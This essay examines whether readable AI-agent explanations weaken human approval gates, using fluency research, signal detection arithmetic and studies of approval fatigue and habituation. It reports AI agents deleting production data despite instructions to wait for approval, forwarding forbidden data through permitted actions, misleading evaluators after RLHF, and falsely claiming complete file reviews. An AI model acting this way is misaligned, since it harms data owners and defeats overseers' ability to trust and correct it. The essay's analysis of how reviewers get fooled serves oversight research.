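# Do fluent explanations weaken human approval of AI agents' actions?

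## Approval gates, explanations and ease of reading

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account, so it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. A separate program, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe agents that repeat this cycle hundreds of times in one session on a user's own computer, with the user's privileges.

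An approval gate is a point in the agent's cycle where it must stop until a person, the reviewer, allows or refuses a specific action or plan. Most gates give the reviewer something to read, and often the agent has written part of it. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe a statement more when it is easy to process. The best-known case is the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer to people who have met it before. Because language models write very readable prose, their explanations might lead reviewers to approve actions they should refuse.

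### What appears at the gate

Suppose that the person who looks after a small company's server asks an agent to free some disk space. After inspecting the disk, the agent requests permission to delete "old backup files". Two kinds of text can appear on the reviewer's screen. One is the action record, the exact command that will run:

`rm -r /srv/backups/2023 /srv/backups/latest`

Here `rm` deletes, `-r` makes it delete everything inside a folder too, and the rest of the line names two folders. The other text is the explanation, in which the agent describes the action and gives its reason: "I plan to delete old backup files to free disk space. I think newer copies exist."

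The harness copies the action record from the tool call, so the record matches what will run. The model writes the explanation, which may not match. In this case the request is dangerous because the command names the folder `latest`, which holds the company's newest backups. If the command had named only the 2023 folder, which nobody at the company needs, the request would have been safe, and the agent could have sent the same explanation.

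A reviewer who sees only the explanation therefore cannot tell the dangerous request from the safe one. A reviewer who sees only the action record can, if they know what `rm -r` does and notice the second folder. A screen with both texts lets the reviewer compare them, but the reviewer may not do so, and the explanation is far easier to read than the action record. The worry that fluent explanations weaken approval applies most directly to this combined screen.

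Real action records are often harder to read than the one above. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word with another in a file. The reviewer had to judge a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for both words. Short commands can be just as opaque. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted uninformative approval prompts among the causes of 31.

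A record can be easy to read and still leave out the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to email a report to an approved auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, but several steps earlier the agent built the report from raw invoice rows, although the user had said to send only summary totals. In the backup example, if the agent had earlier moved this year's only backups into the 2023 folder, a careful reader would still approve the harmless-looking command, and the backups would be lost.

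The same study tested the effect of showing people the exact arguments of a call. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments approved 52 of 120 and took longer (a median of 23.4 seconds against 16.3). Approvals of safe requests hardly differed, at 110 and 108 of 120. With so few people per screen, the gap is suggestive at best, but it is in the direction the backup example would predict. Missing arguments would also explain only some of the unsafe approvals, since people who saw the exact arguments still approved more than 40% of the unsafe requests.

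### Why gates carry weight

An approval gate matters most when the action can't be undone. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could establish whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. The agent did this with a single call, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A person at an approval gate would have had one chance to stop that call.

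The approval gate has to be part of the software, so that it holds back a call whatever the model does. A model can fail to follow a written instruction to wait for approval. Fortune (2025) reported that entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's agent on the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

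The number of decisions that reach a person depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a manual mode that, according to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*, asks the user to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode by default. No mode automatically approves an `rm` command that the software recognises as aimed at a critical path, unless a user of the most permissive mode has switched that protection off. If other products take the same approach, reviewers may see fewer requests, and a larger share of those may be serious.

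The EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware that they may trust a system's output automatically or too much, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. This duty does not yet apply. The Act calls the tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively, but it sets no figure for how many dangerous outputs an overseer must catch. A provider could arguably meet much of the automation bias clause with a warning, whether or not the warning changes anybody's decisions.

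The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so no provider is bound by it as of December 2026. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in August 2030. An agent that tidies a company's server would probably not be classed as high-risk unless its specific use made it so.

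### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to perceive, read or understand. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* describes it as the subjective experience of ease or effort that accompanies mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. Fluency therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. A system administrator may read `rm -r` as easily as an English sentence, while a colleague in sales may not understand it at all.

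The ease can come from several sources. Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing. A designer can change it through type size or contrast, for instance by putting the explanation in large black letters and the command in small grey ones. Linguistic fluency comes from familiar words, simple syntax and names that are easy to pronounce. Retrieval fluency is the ease with which something comes to mind. According to Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, people's judgments are more in line with the arguments they recall when recalling them feels easy. On this account, a reviewer who immediately remembers losing files to a careless deletion would give that reason to refuse more weight than a reviewer who had to search their memory for it.

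Psychologists also distinguish absolute fluency from relative fluency, which is how easy something is to process compared with something else. An approval gate may already provide that comparison by showing a plain English sentence beside a line of shell code.

Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) conclude that evaluations typically rise with fluency but can also rise with disfluency, for example when people connect difficulty with value. A reviewer who takes dense jargon as a mark of expertise might well trust an opaque explanation more than a clear one. Fluency is also distinct from automation bias, which concerns reliance on a system's output regardless of how well it reads.

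Fluency is separate from confidence, completeness, plausibility and correctness, though people often imply all of these when they call an explanation fluent. Rewriting the agent's explanation to change one quality at a time shows how they differ.

| What changes | The explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | I plan to delete old backup files to free disk space. I think newer copies exist. |
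| Fluency, lowered | Old backup files' deletion, to free disk space, is what I plan. Newer copies, I think, exist. |
| Confident wording, raised | I plan to delete old backup files to free disk space. I am certain newer copies exist. |
| Length, raised | I plan to delete old backup files to free disk space. The files are backups, they are old, and deleting them will free space on the disk. I think newer copies exist. |
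| Plausibility, lowered | I plan to delete old backup files to fix the printer. I think newer copies exist. |

The less fluent version makes the same claims with the same degree of doubt and is one word longer than the original. The confident version is just as easy to read, but it commits the agent to more. The long version repeats itself and adds no facts. The printer version keeps the original grammar and word count, but its reason no longer fits what most people know about printers.

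Correctness has no row in the table because it can change while the explanation stays the same. The original wording is accurate if the command names only the 2023 folder. If the command also names `/srv/backups/latest`, the words "old backup files" are false, although the explanation is unchanged and just as easy to read. The second sentence's claim that "newer copies exist" is true when the reviewer reads it but becomes false if the reviewer approves the command.

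These qualities are harder to separate in actual explanations than in a table. Repetition makes a text longer and also easier to read, and a reason that makes no sense tends to slow the reader down. If an experiment compares a polished, confident paragraph with a clumsy, hesitant one, the two differ in at least fluency and confidence, so a difference in approvals would not show the effect of fluency in particular.

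### Measuring what the reviewer does

Reviewers can make two kinds of error, so two rates describe their performance. The catch rate, H, is the share of dangerous requests they refuse, and the false refusal rate, F, is the share of safe requests they refuse. Both require each request to be labelled independently of the reviewer's decision, and the labelling takes some thought. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts the actions in a simulated working day into those the task required and those that overreached it. It treats participants' personal preferences as a separate standard, because they can conflict with what the task required.

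Signal detection theory turns H and F into a measure of discernment and a measure of leniency. It assumes that every request produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses when the level passes a threshold. Dangerous requests produce more suspicion on average than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version of the theory both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. Then:

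d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) = 0, z(60%) ≈ 0.25 and z(10%) ≈ −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that dangerous requests produce and the average that safe ones produce. At d′ = 0, the reviewer cannot tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for refusing, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means the reviewer needs more suspicion before refusing, and so approves more readily.

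Suppose a reviewer refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones, so that d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.53 and c = −½(0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51. The company then switches to an agent with smoother explanations, and the catch rate drops from 60% to 40%. The meaning of this drop depends on the false refusal rate after the switch. The table shows two possibilities, each applied to 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous.

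| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Requests approved | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 875 | 20 |
| Both rates fall | 40% | 4% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 942 | 30 |
| Only the catch rate falls | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 885 | 30 |

If both rates fall, sensitivity (d′) barely changes, and the reviewer has only become more lenient towards all requests. If only the catch rate falls, d′ drops by a third, and the reviewer has become worse at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. In both cases the reviewer approves 30 dangerous requests instead of 20, but the remedies would differ. A lenient reviewer might need only a reason to be stricter. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs better evidence on the screen, because being stricter would mostly mean refusing more safe requests along with the dangerous ones.

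The same arithmetic can be applied to real data from Hossain and colleagues. They report approval rates for unsafe and safe requests side by side, because a screen can cut unsafe approvals just by making people reject everything. Pooled over participants, their counts give d′ ≈ 1.26 and c ≈ 0.75 for the short description, and d′ ≈ 1.45 and c ≈ 0.56 when the exact arguments are shown. On these figures, people who saw the arguments were somewhat better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also readier to refuse. The formulas break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. In the study of permission policies, an automated reviewer escalated 10 of 18 actions to a person, including all seven that went beyond the task. Counting those escalations as refusals gives a catch rate of 100% and no finite d′.

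Companies that run agents can easily count how often their users click "approve", but that figure combines safe and dangerous requests. In the table, approvals rise from 875 to 885 when the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40% and nothing else changes. They would also rise to 885 if the reviewer stayed the same and the agent improved, making 30 dangerous requests per thousand instead of 50. The reviewer would then refuse 18 dangerous requests and 97 safe ones, and only 12 dangerous actions would go through. The figure of 942 is no more informative, because someone who refused 58 requests at random would also produce it, while catching about three of the 50 dangerous ones.

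## The case that fluent explanations weaken the gate

The worry about readable explanations rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Ease of processing raises people's belief in a statement and their certainty about it.
2. In machine-written text, ease no longer tracks accuracy.
3. Reviewers judge the explanation more than the action.
4. Reviewers who feel certain check less.

If all four are true, fluent explanations should lead reviewers to approve more harmful actions. A reviewer could believe "newer copies exist" because the sentence reads easily, and approve the deletion. Or they could be so sure of the explanation that they don't check the command and miss the folder called `latest`.

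The two routes do different damage. The reviewer in the earlier example refused 60% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones. Those figures would fit someone who compares the explanation with the action record for half of all requests and always decides those correctly. For the other half, they rely on the explanation alone and approve 80% of dangerous and safe requests alike. The table changes one of these habits at a time.

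| Reviewer | Requests checked | Unchecked requests approved | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Believes more | 50% | 90% | 55% | 5% |
| Checks less | 25% | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| Both | 25% | 90% | 32.5% | 7.5% |

In this model, the catch rate minus the false refusal rate always equals the share of requests checked. A shift in belief leaves that gap at 50 points, and even a reviewer who approved every unchecked request would still catch half of the dangerous ones. A loss of checking halves the gap. Real checking is less reliable than the model assumes, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved unsafe requests with the exact arguments in front of them. A reviewer who already believes the explanation may also interpret the command to fit it, so belief could do harm even when the reviewer checks.

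### Ease raises belief and certainty

The evidence for this premise comes from experiments on judgments of truth and certainty. Participants typically judge trivia with little at stake, whereas a reviewer can see the command and may have to live with the result. That is a fair objection for the parts of an explanation that the reviewer can check against something else. But while the command shows which folders the agent will delete, it can't show whether newer copies exist, and a reviewer who doesn't know has only the agent's explanation to rely on.

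*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier experiments showing that plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lack prior knowledge. Plausibility differs from ease of reading, but people who know little are probably more easily swayed by both. The premise is therefore easier to defend for a reviewer who barely knows the server than for the administrator who made the backups.

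### In machine-written text, ease no longer tracks accuracy

When people wrote everything, it made some sense to trust a well-written text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with costly signalling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only when it is too hard to fake. Writing well used to take education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign of competence.

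Suppose a polished text brings its writer a benefit B, and producing it takes effort C₁ for a competent writer and C₂ for an incompetent one. If C₁ < B < C₂, only competent writers will produce polished text, so readers can tell the two apart by their prose. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. A language model reduces both C₁ and C₂ to nearly zero, so everybody produces polished text and readers can no longer infer anything about the writer from it (a pooling equilibrium). Zhang and colleagues think readers then keep trusting polished text as if it still took effort to produce, and they call this the Fluency Trap.

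Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for coding jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models, closely tailored proposals predicted that the worker would complete the job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

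The employers adapted, and reviewers might too, but adapting did not restore the information the employers had lost. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers also find out whether a worker finished the job, while a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless actions without learning which explanations were accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which warnings that AI can be wrong lowered people's overall trust in a system but did not reduce their reliance on particular misleading articles. A reviewer could likewise distrust agents in general but still believe a particular explanation.

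Another objection is that if every agent writes equally well, ease of reading cannot make one request look safer than another, and reviewers may stop noticing it. But whenever a gate shows both a plain sentence and a line of shell code, the sentence would still be easier to read.

Zhang and colleagues propose showing readers how much evidence supports a text. Their measure, provenance density, starts by splitting the text into factual claims and searching the web for each one. Every source found gets a weight, which is its reputation (1 for sites such as Wikipedia or a government agency, 0.1 for Reddit, 0.5 for most others) multiplied by the cube of how well it matches the claim's keywords. The score is then:

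D = (1 − P) × tanh[⅕ × Σ E^1.2]

E is the total weight of the sources for one claim, and it is summed over all the claims. The tanh function keeps the result below 1. P is the share of pairs that contradict each other when the language model answers the same question five times. With no contradictions, five claims with one perfect source each score tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and a single such claim scores about 0.20. If four of the ten pairs contradict each other, the five-claim score drops from 0.76 to 0.46.

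To test the provenance display, researchers asked 81 people to each rate three short summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers had written the false summaries, including one about an invented Hua Dynasty, to match the accurate ones in length and tone. With neither a banner nor the display, people rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the accurate text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. With a "Made with AI" banner, the averages were 5.04 for the fabrications and 6.70 for the accurate text. With the provenance display, they were 3.93 and 8.08.

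The display did so well partly because the researchers set it to be right every time. When they ran the real measure on 200 machine-written answers, it barely separated false answers from true ones, with an AUC of 0.535 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Someone at an approval gate also could not use a web search to check whether a company's server holds newer backups, so a version for agents would need to compare each claim with the agent's logs and files.

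The experiment also doesn't demonstrate the Fluency Trap itself, because all the summaries were equally polished and there was no clumsy version for comparison. Some participants said they had judged the text by its wording and flow. But the only accurate summary shown without a signal was about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, so differences between the topics may have hidden some ability to tell true from false.

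### Training that rewards convincing text

Training models on people's ratings may also widen the gap between sounding right and being right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after this training.

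In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They also saw the model's argument for its answer. The training reward came from either a model of human judgments on the same task or a model based on general chatbot ratings. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The training reward for that task depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, which stood in for human judgment.

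Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table's first results column covers items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
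| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the reading task, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other before training, which gave evaluators an easy way to catch it. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. These results fit the idea that training can remove cues people rely on. The programs, by contrast, became less readable after training, and their logic was more tangled. People still accepted more of the faulty ones, and evaluators who could not follow the code relied on tests that those programs passed.

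Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have had this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that assigned the reward was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but could not check whether it was correct.

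Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repaired the version of Wen and colleagues' experiment that used general chatbot ratings, giving both models the full text and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer traded correctness for reward. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since hurried people cannot check long texts either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study, in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. However, the original experiment is weak evidence about how often normal training produces such models.

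Agents' reports on their own work provide more recent evidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent how it had scoped the review. Every set of files was small enough for the models to take in at once. A program then compared the files with the log of each agent's tool calls.

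In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread, even though one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of these misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

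Smyth and colleagues suggest an explanation close to the costly-signal argument, which is that harder tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little. They designed their scenarios to be demanding, so the rates may not apply to easier jobs. The texts were also final reports, not requests for approval, and the researchers did not test whether the false ones read more smoothly than the honest ones. The study is useful for approval gates because it shows that an agent can misdescribe its own actions even when the log already contains the correct information.

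### Reviewers judge the explanation more than the action

If reviewers respond mainly to the explanation, an empty one might work nearly as well as a good one. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

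| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked almost exactly as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Approving an agent's action resembles both favours, because it takes one click, less trouble than waiting for five photocopies, but could lose the company a database. Langer and colleagues predicted that people would attend to the content of a request once agreeing took effort. Approving at a gate takes little effort even when the stakes are high, so on their theory the small-favour result applies. If attention depends on the stakes instead, an empty reason should do little for a request that looks serious, though it could still help a dangerous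 one that looks routine.

The data are too thin to support much of this. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point advantage of the empty reason for small favours has a standard error of 14 points. The theory depends on the difference between small and large favours, which is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran further copying-machine studies and did not replicate the result. People were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is reasonable, but a designer can't use it to predict which state a reviewer will be in.

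Langer and colleagues also tested written messages, which are closer to an approval prompt, by mailing a pointless questionnaire to doctors and to people from the telephone directory. Among doctors, 11 of 20 returned it when the covering letter had a form the researchers considered familiar, and 6 of 19 did when it didn't. In the other group, 4 of 20 returned it with the familiar form and 7 of 19 without it. The researchers concluded that different people have different expectations of a letter, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

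In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek, Kremer and Hussmann tested the idea with software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. However, with about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and saying that one trusts a meal recommender is very different from approving a deletion.

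Explanations can also make people more suspicious. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, full explanations lowered people's trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or too complex. If they are right, the result is evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust, but it is consistent with the idea that people trust easy explanations more. By contrast, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems with explanations persuaded people more than honest systems did. The misleading explanations may have been persuasive because of their content, regardless of how easy they were to read.

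All these experiments vary the reason people receive, but the premise is about how much the reason influences them compared with the action itself. Hossain and colleagues' study is more relevant to that comparison. People who saw the exact arguments approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests, which suggests that the action record had some influence. A proper test would vary the explanation and the record independently and measure which changes more decisions.

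### Reviewers who feel certain check less

Wen and colleagues found that evaluators became worse at spotting errors after the model was trained, even though they put in at least as much effort. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. This points to the belief route, rather than to people checking less because they already feel sure and expect to gain little from it.

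This weakens the premise less than it seems to, because time spent cannot reveal a loss of checking when everyone uses all the time available. The evaluators did their extra testing on programs that were harder to read, as one would expect if difficulty makes people check more. Wen and colleagues also paid the evaluators more for correct judgments, and the evaluators had no other task. A reviewer at an approval gate usually has other work waiting and can close the request with one click.

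The premise holds only for reviewers who would otherwise have checked the action record. A fluent explanation can't reduce checking by someone who already approves every request without looking at the record, and a clumsier explanation would not make them start unless it gave them a reason to look.

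## The case that habit and volume matter more

According to a rival view, the style of an explanation hardly matters because most reviewers never read it. They face too many requests, almost all of them harmless, and learn to approve without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

Many people respond to the volume of approval prompts by turning them off. Zhong and colleagues found that user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of file damage. In 80 reports the action went through automatically, often because the user had chosen to allow everything rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session. The wording of an explanation can't have influenced those approvals. Longer tasks will add more prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve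 every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, so people should make decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how users respond to real approval requests. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval.

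The 97% is weak evidence by itself because it counts safe and dangerous commands together. The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. Sixty-two per cent of users had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

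Some of these users may trust the agent, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic also tested how people respond to a plainly dangerous permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

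Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The swap changed only the command on the screen. Anthropic did not compare different explanations, so the study can't show that fluent wording caused the testers' failure. It can't rule that out either, because an influence that was the same for every tester would not show up in the results.

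The volume account predicts the drop from 17% to 5%. However, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so fatigue that built up during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The rest could come from habits the testers already had, or from not understanding the command. The drop may also be partly due to a change in who was still answering prompts. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic did not report whether the timing of the command was randomized.

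The testers also worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code, and had little to lose. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. The catch rate in real use could therefore be higher. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for safe commands in the study, so we can't tell from its figures whether reviewers were lenient or couldn't recognise danger.

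Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Its evidence from real use came from sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action at least as serious as damaging a live system that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The study is better evidence of how people typically review actions than of what a careful person can do.

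### Habituation

Habituation means paying less attention to something after seeing it many times. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling with later ones. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. In an earlier scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues saw the same decline for images of ordinary software, although it was steeper for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

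Less brain activity does not necessarily mean worse decisions, because a familiar image takes less work to recognise. The behavioural evidence comes from *Tuning out security warnings*, in which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded permission warnings much less over that time, but the decline was slower when the warnings varied in appearance.

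Phone permission warnings, like approval prompts, present a different request each time in the same familiar format. A new command could in principle renew the reviewer's attention, but only if the reviewer reads it.

Habit can also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those agreements.

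This result complicates the claim that wording doesn't matter to people who act from habit, because the dialog's text and layout helped trigger the habit. An explanation that looks like the last hundred might do the same, even if the reviewer absorbs none of its content.

### Rare dangers

The second mechanism is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

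Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that the effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to remove. It persisted when people had to wait before answering and when they were shown which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes like an L, with a T in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a known T into the 250 real ones helped people find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common. People mostly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. If reviewers behave the same way, practice at spotting dangerous deletions may not help them notice an email that leaks data.

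Searching a picture differs from judging one request, so the miss rates won't transfer directly. But signal detection theory gives a separate reason to expect more misses when danger is rare, even from a reviewer who reads everything. Suppose a share p of requests is dangerous, and approving a dangerous request is R times as bad as refusing a safe one. The threshold for refusing that does the least total damage is then:

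c* = ln[(1 − p) / (p × R)] / d′

The table applies this to the reviewer from the earlier example, whose sensitivity (d′) was 1.53.

| Dangerous requests (p) | Relative cost of a miss (R) | Best threshold (c*) | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 5% | 1 | 1.92 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.00 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 78% | 22% |

When only 1% of requests are dangerous, even an alert, careful reviewer should approve nearly everything if they consider approving a dangerous request and refusing a safe one equally bad. They will be right about 99% of the time. Treating a missed danger as 99 times worse restores the catch rate to 78%, but the reviewer then refuses more than a fifth of safe requests. A developer in the middle of a project would probably not tolerate that for long.

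### Warnings that people heed

Habit does not lead people to ignore every familiar warning. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013, and in five of the six cases they studied, most people did not click through. The rates varied widely. People clicked through 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, 33.0% of its SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot establish a properly secured connection to a website, and 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

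These differences partly fit the volume account. Malware warnings were almost always correct, while SSL warnings often came from harmless configuration mistakes. Chrome users also clicked through the most common SSL error faster and more often than the others (81.8% of the time, against 57.4% for expired certificates). Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue.

"Alice in Warningland" says that a warning's design could matter a great deal, but that appearance was probably not the main reason for the 37-point gap in click-through rates between Firefox's and Chrome's SSL warnings. Firefox remembered a user's decision to proceed, for example, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but proceeded to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for agents can be distorted in the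 same way, because "don't ask again" removes later approvals from the count.

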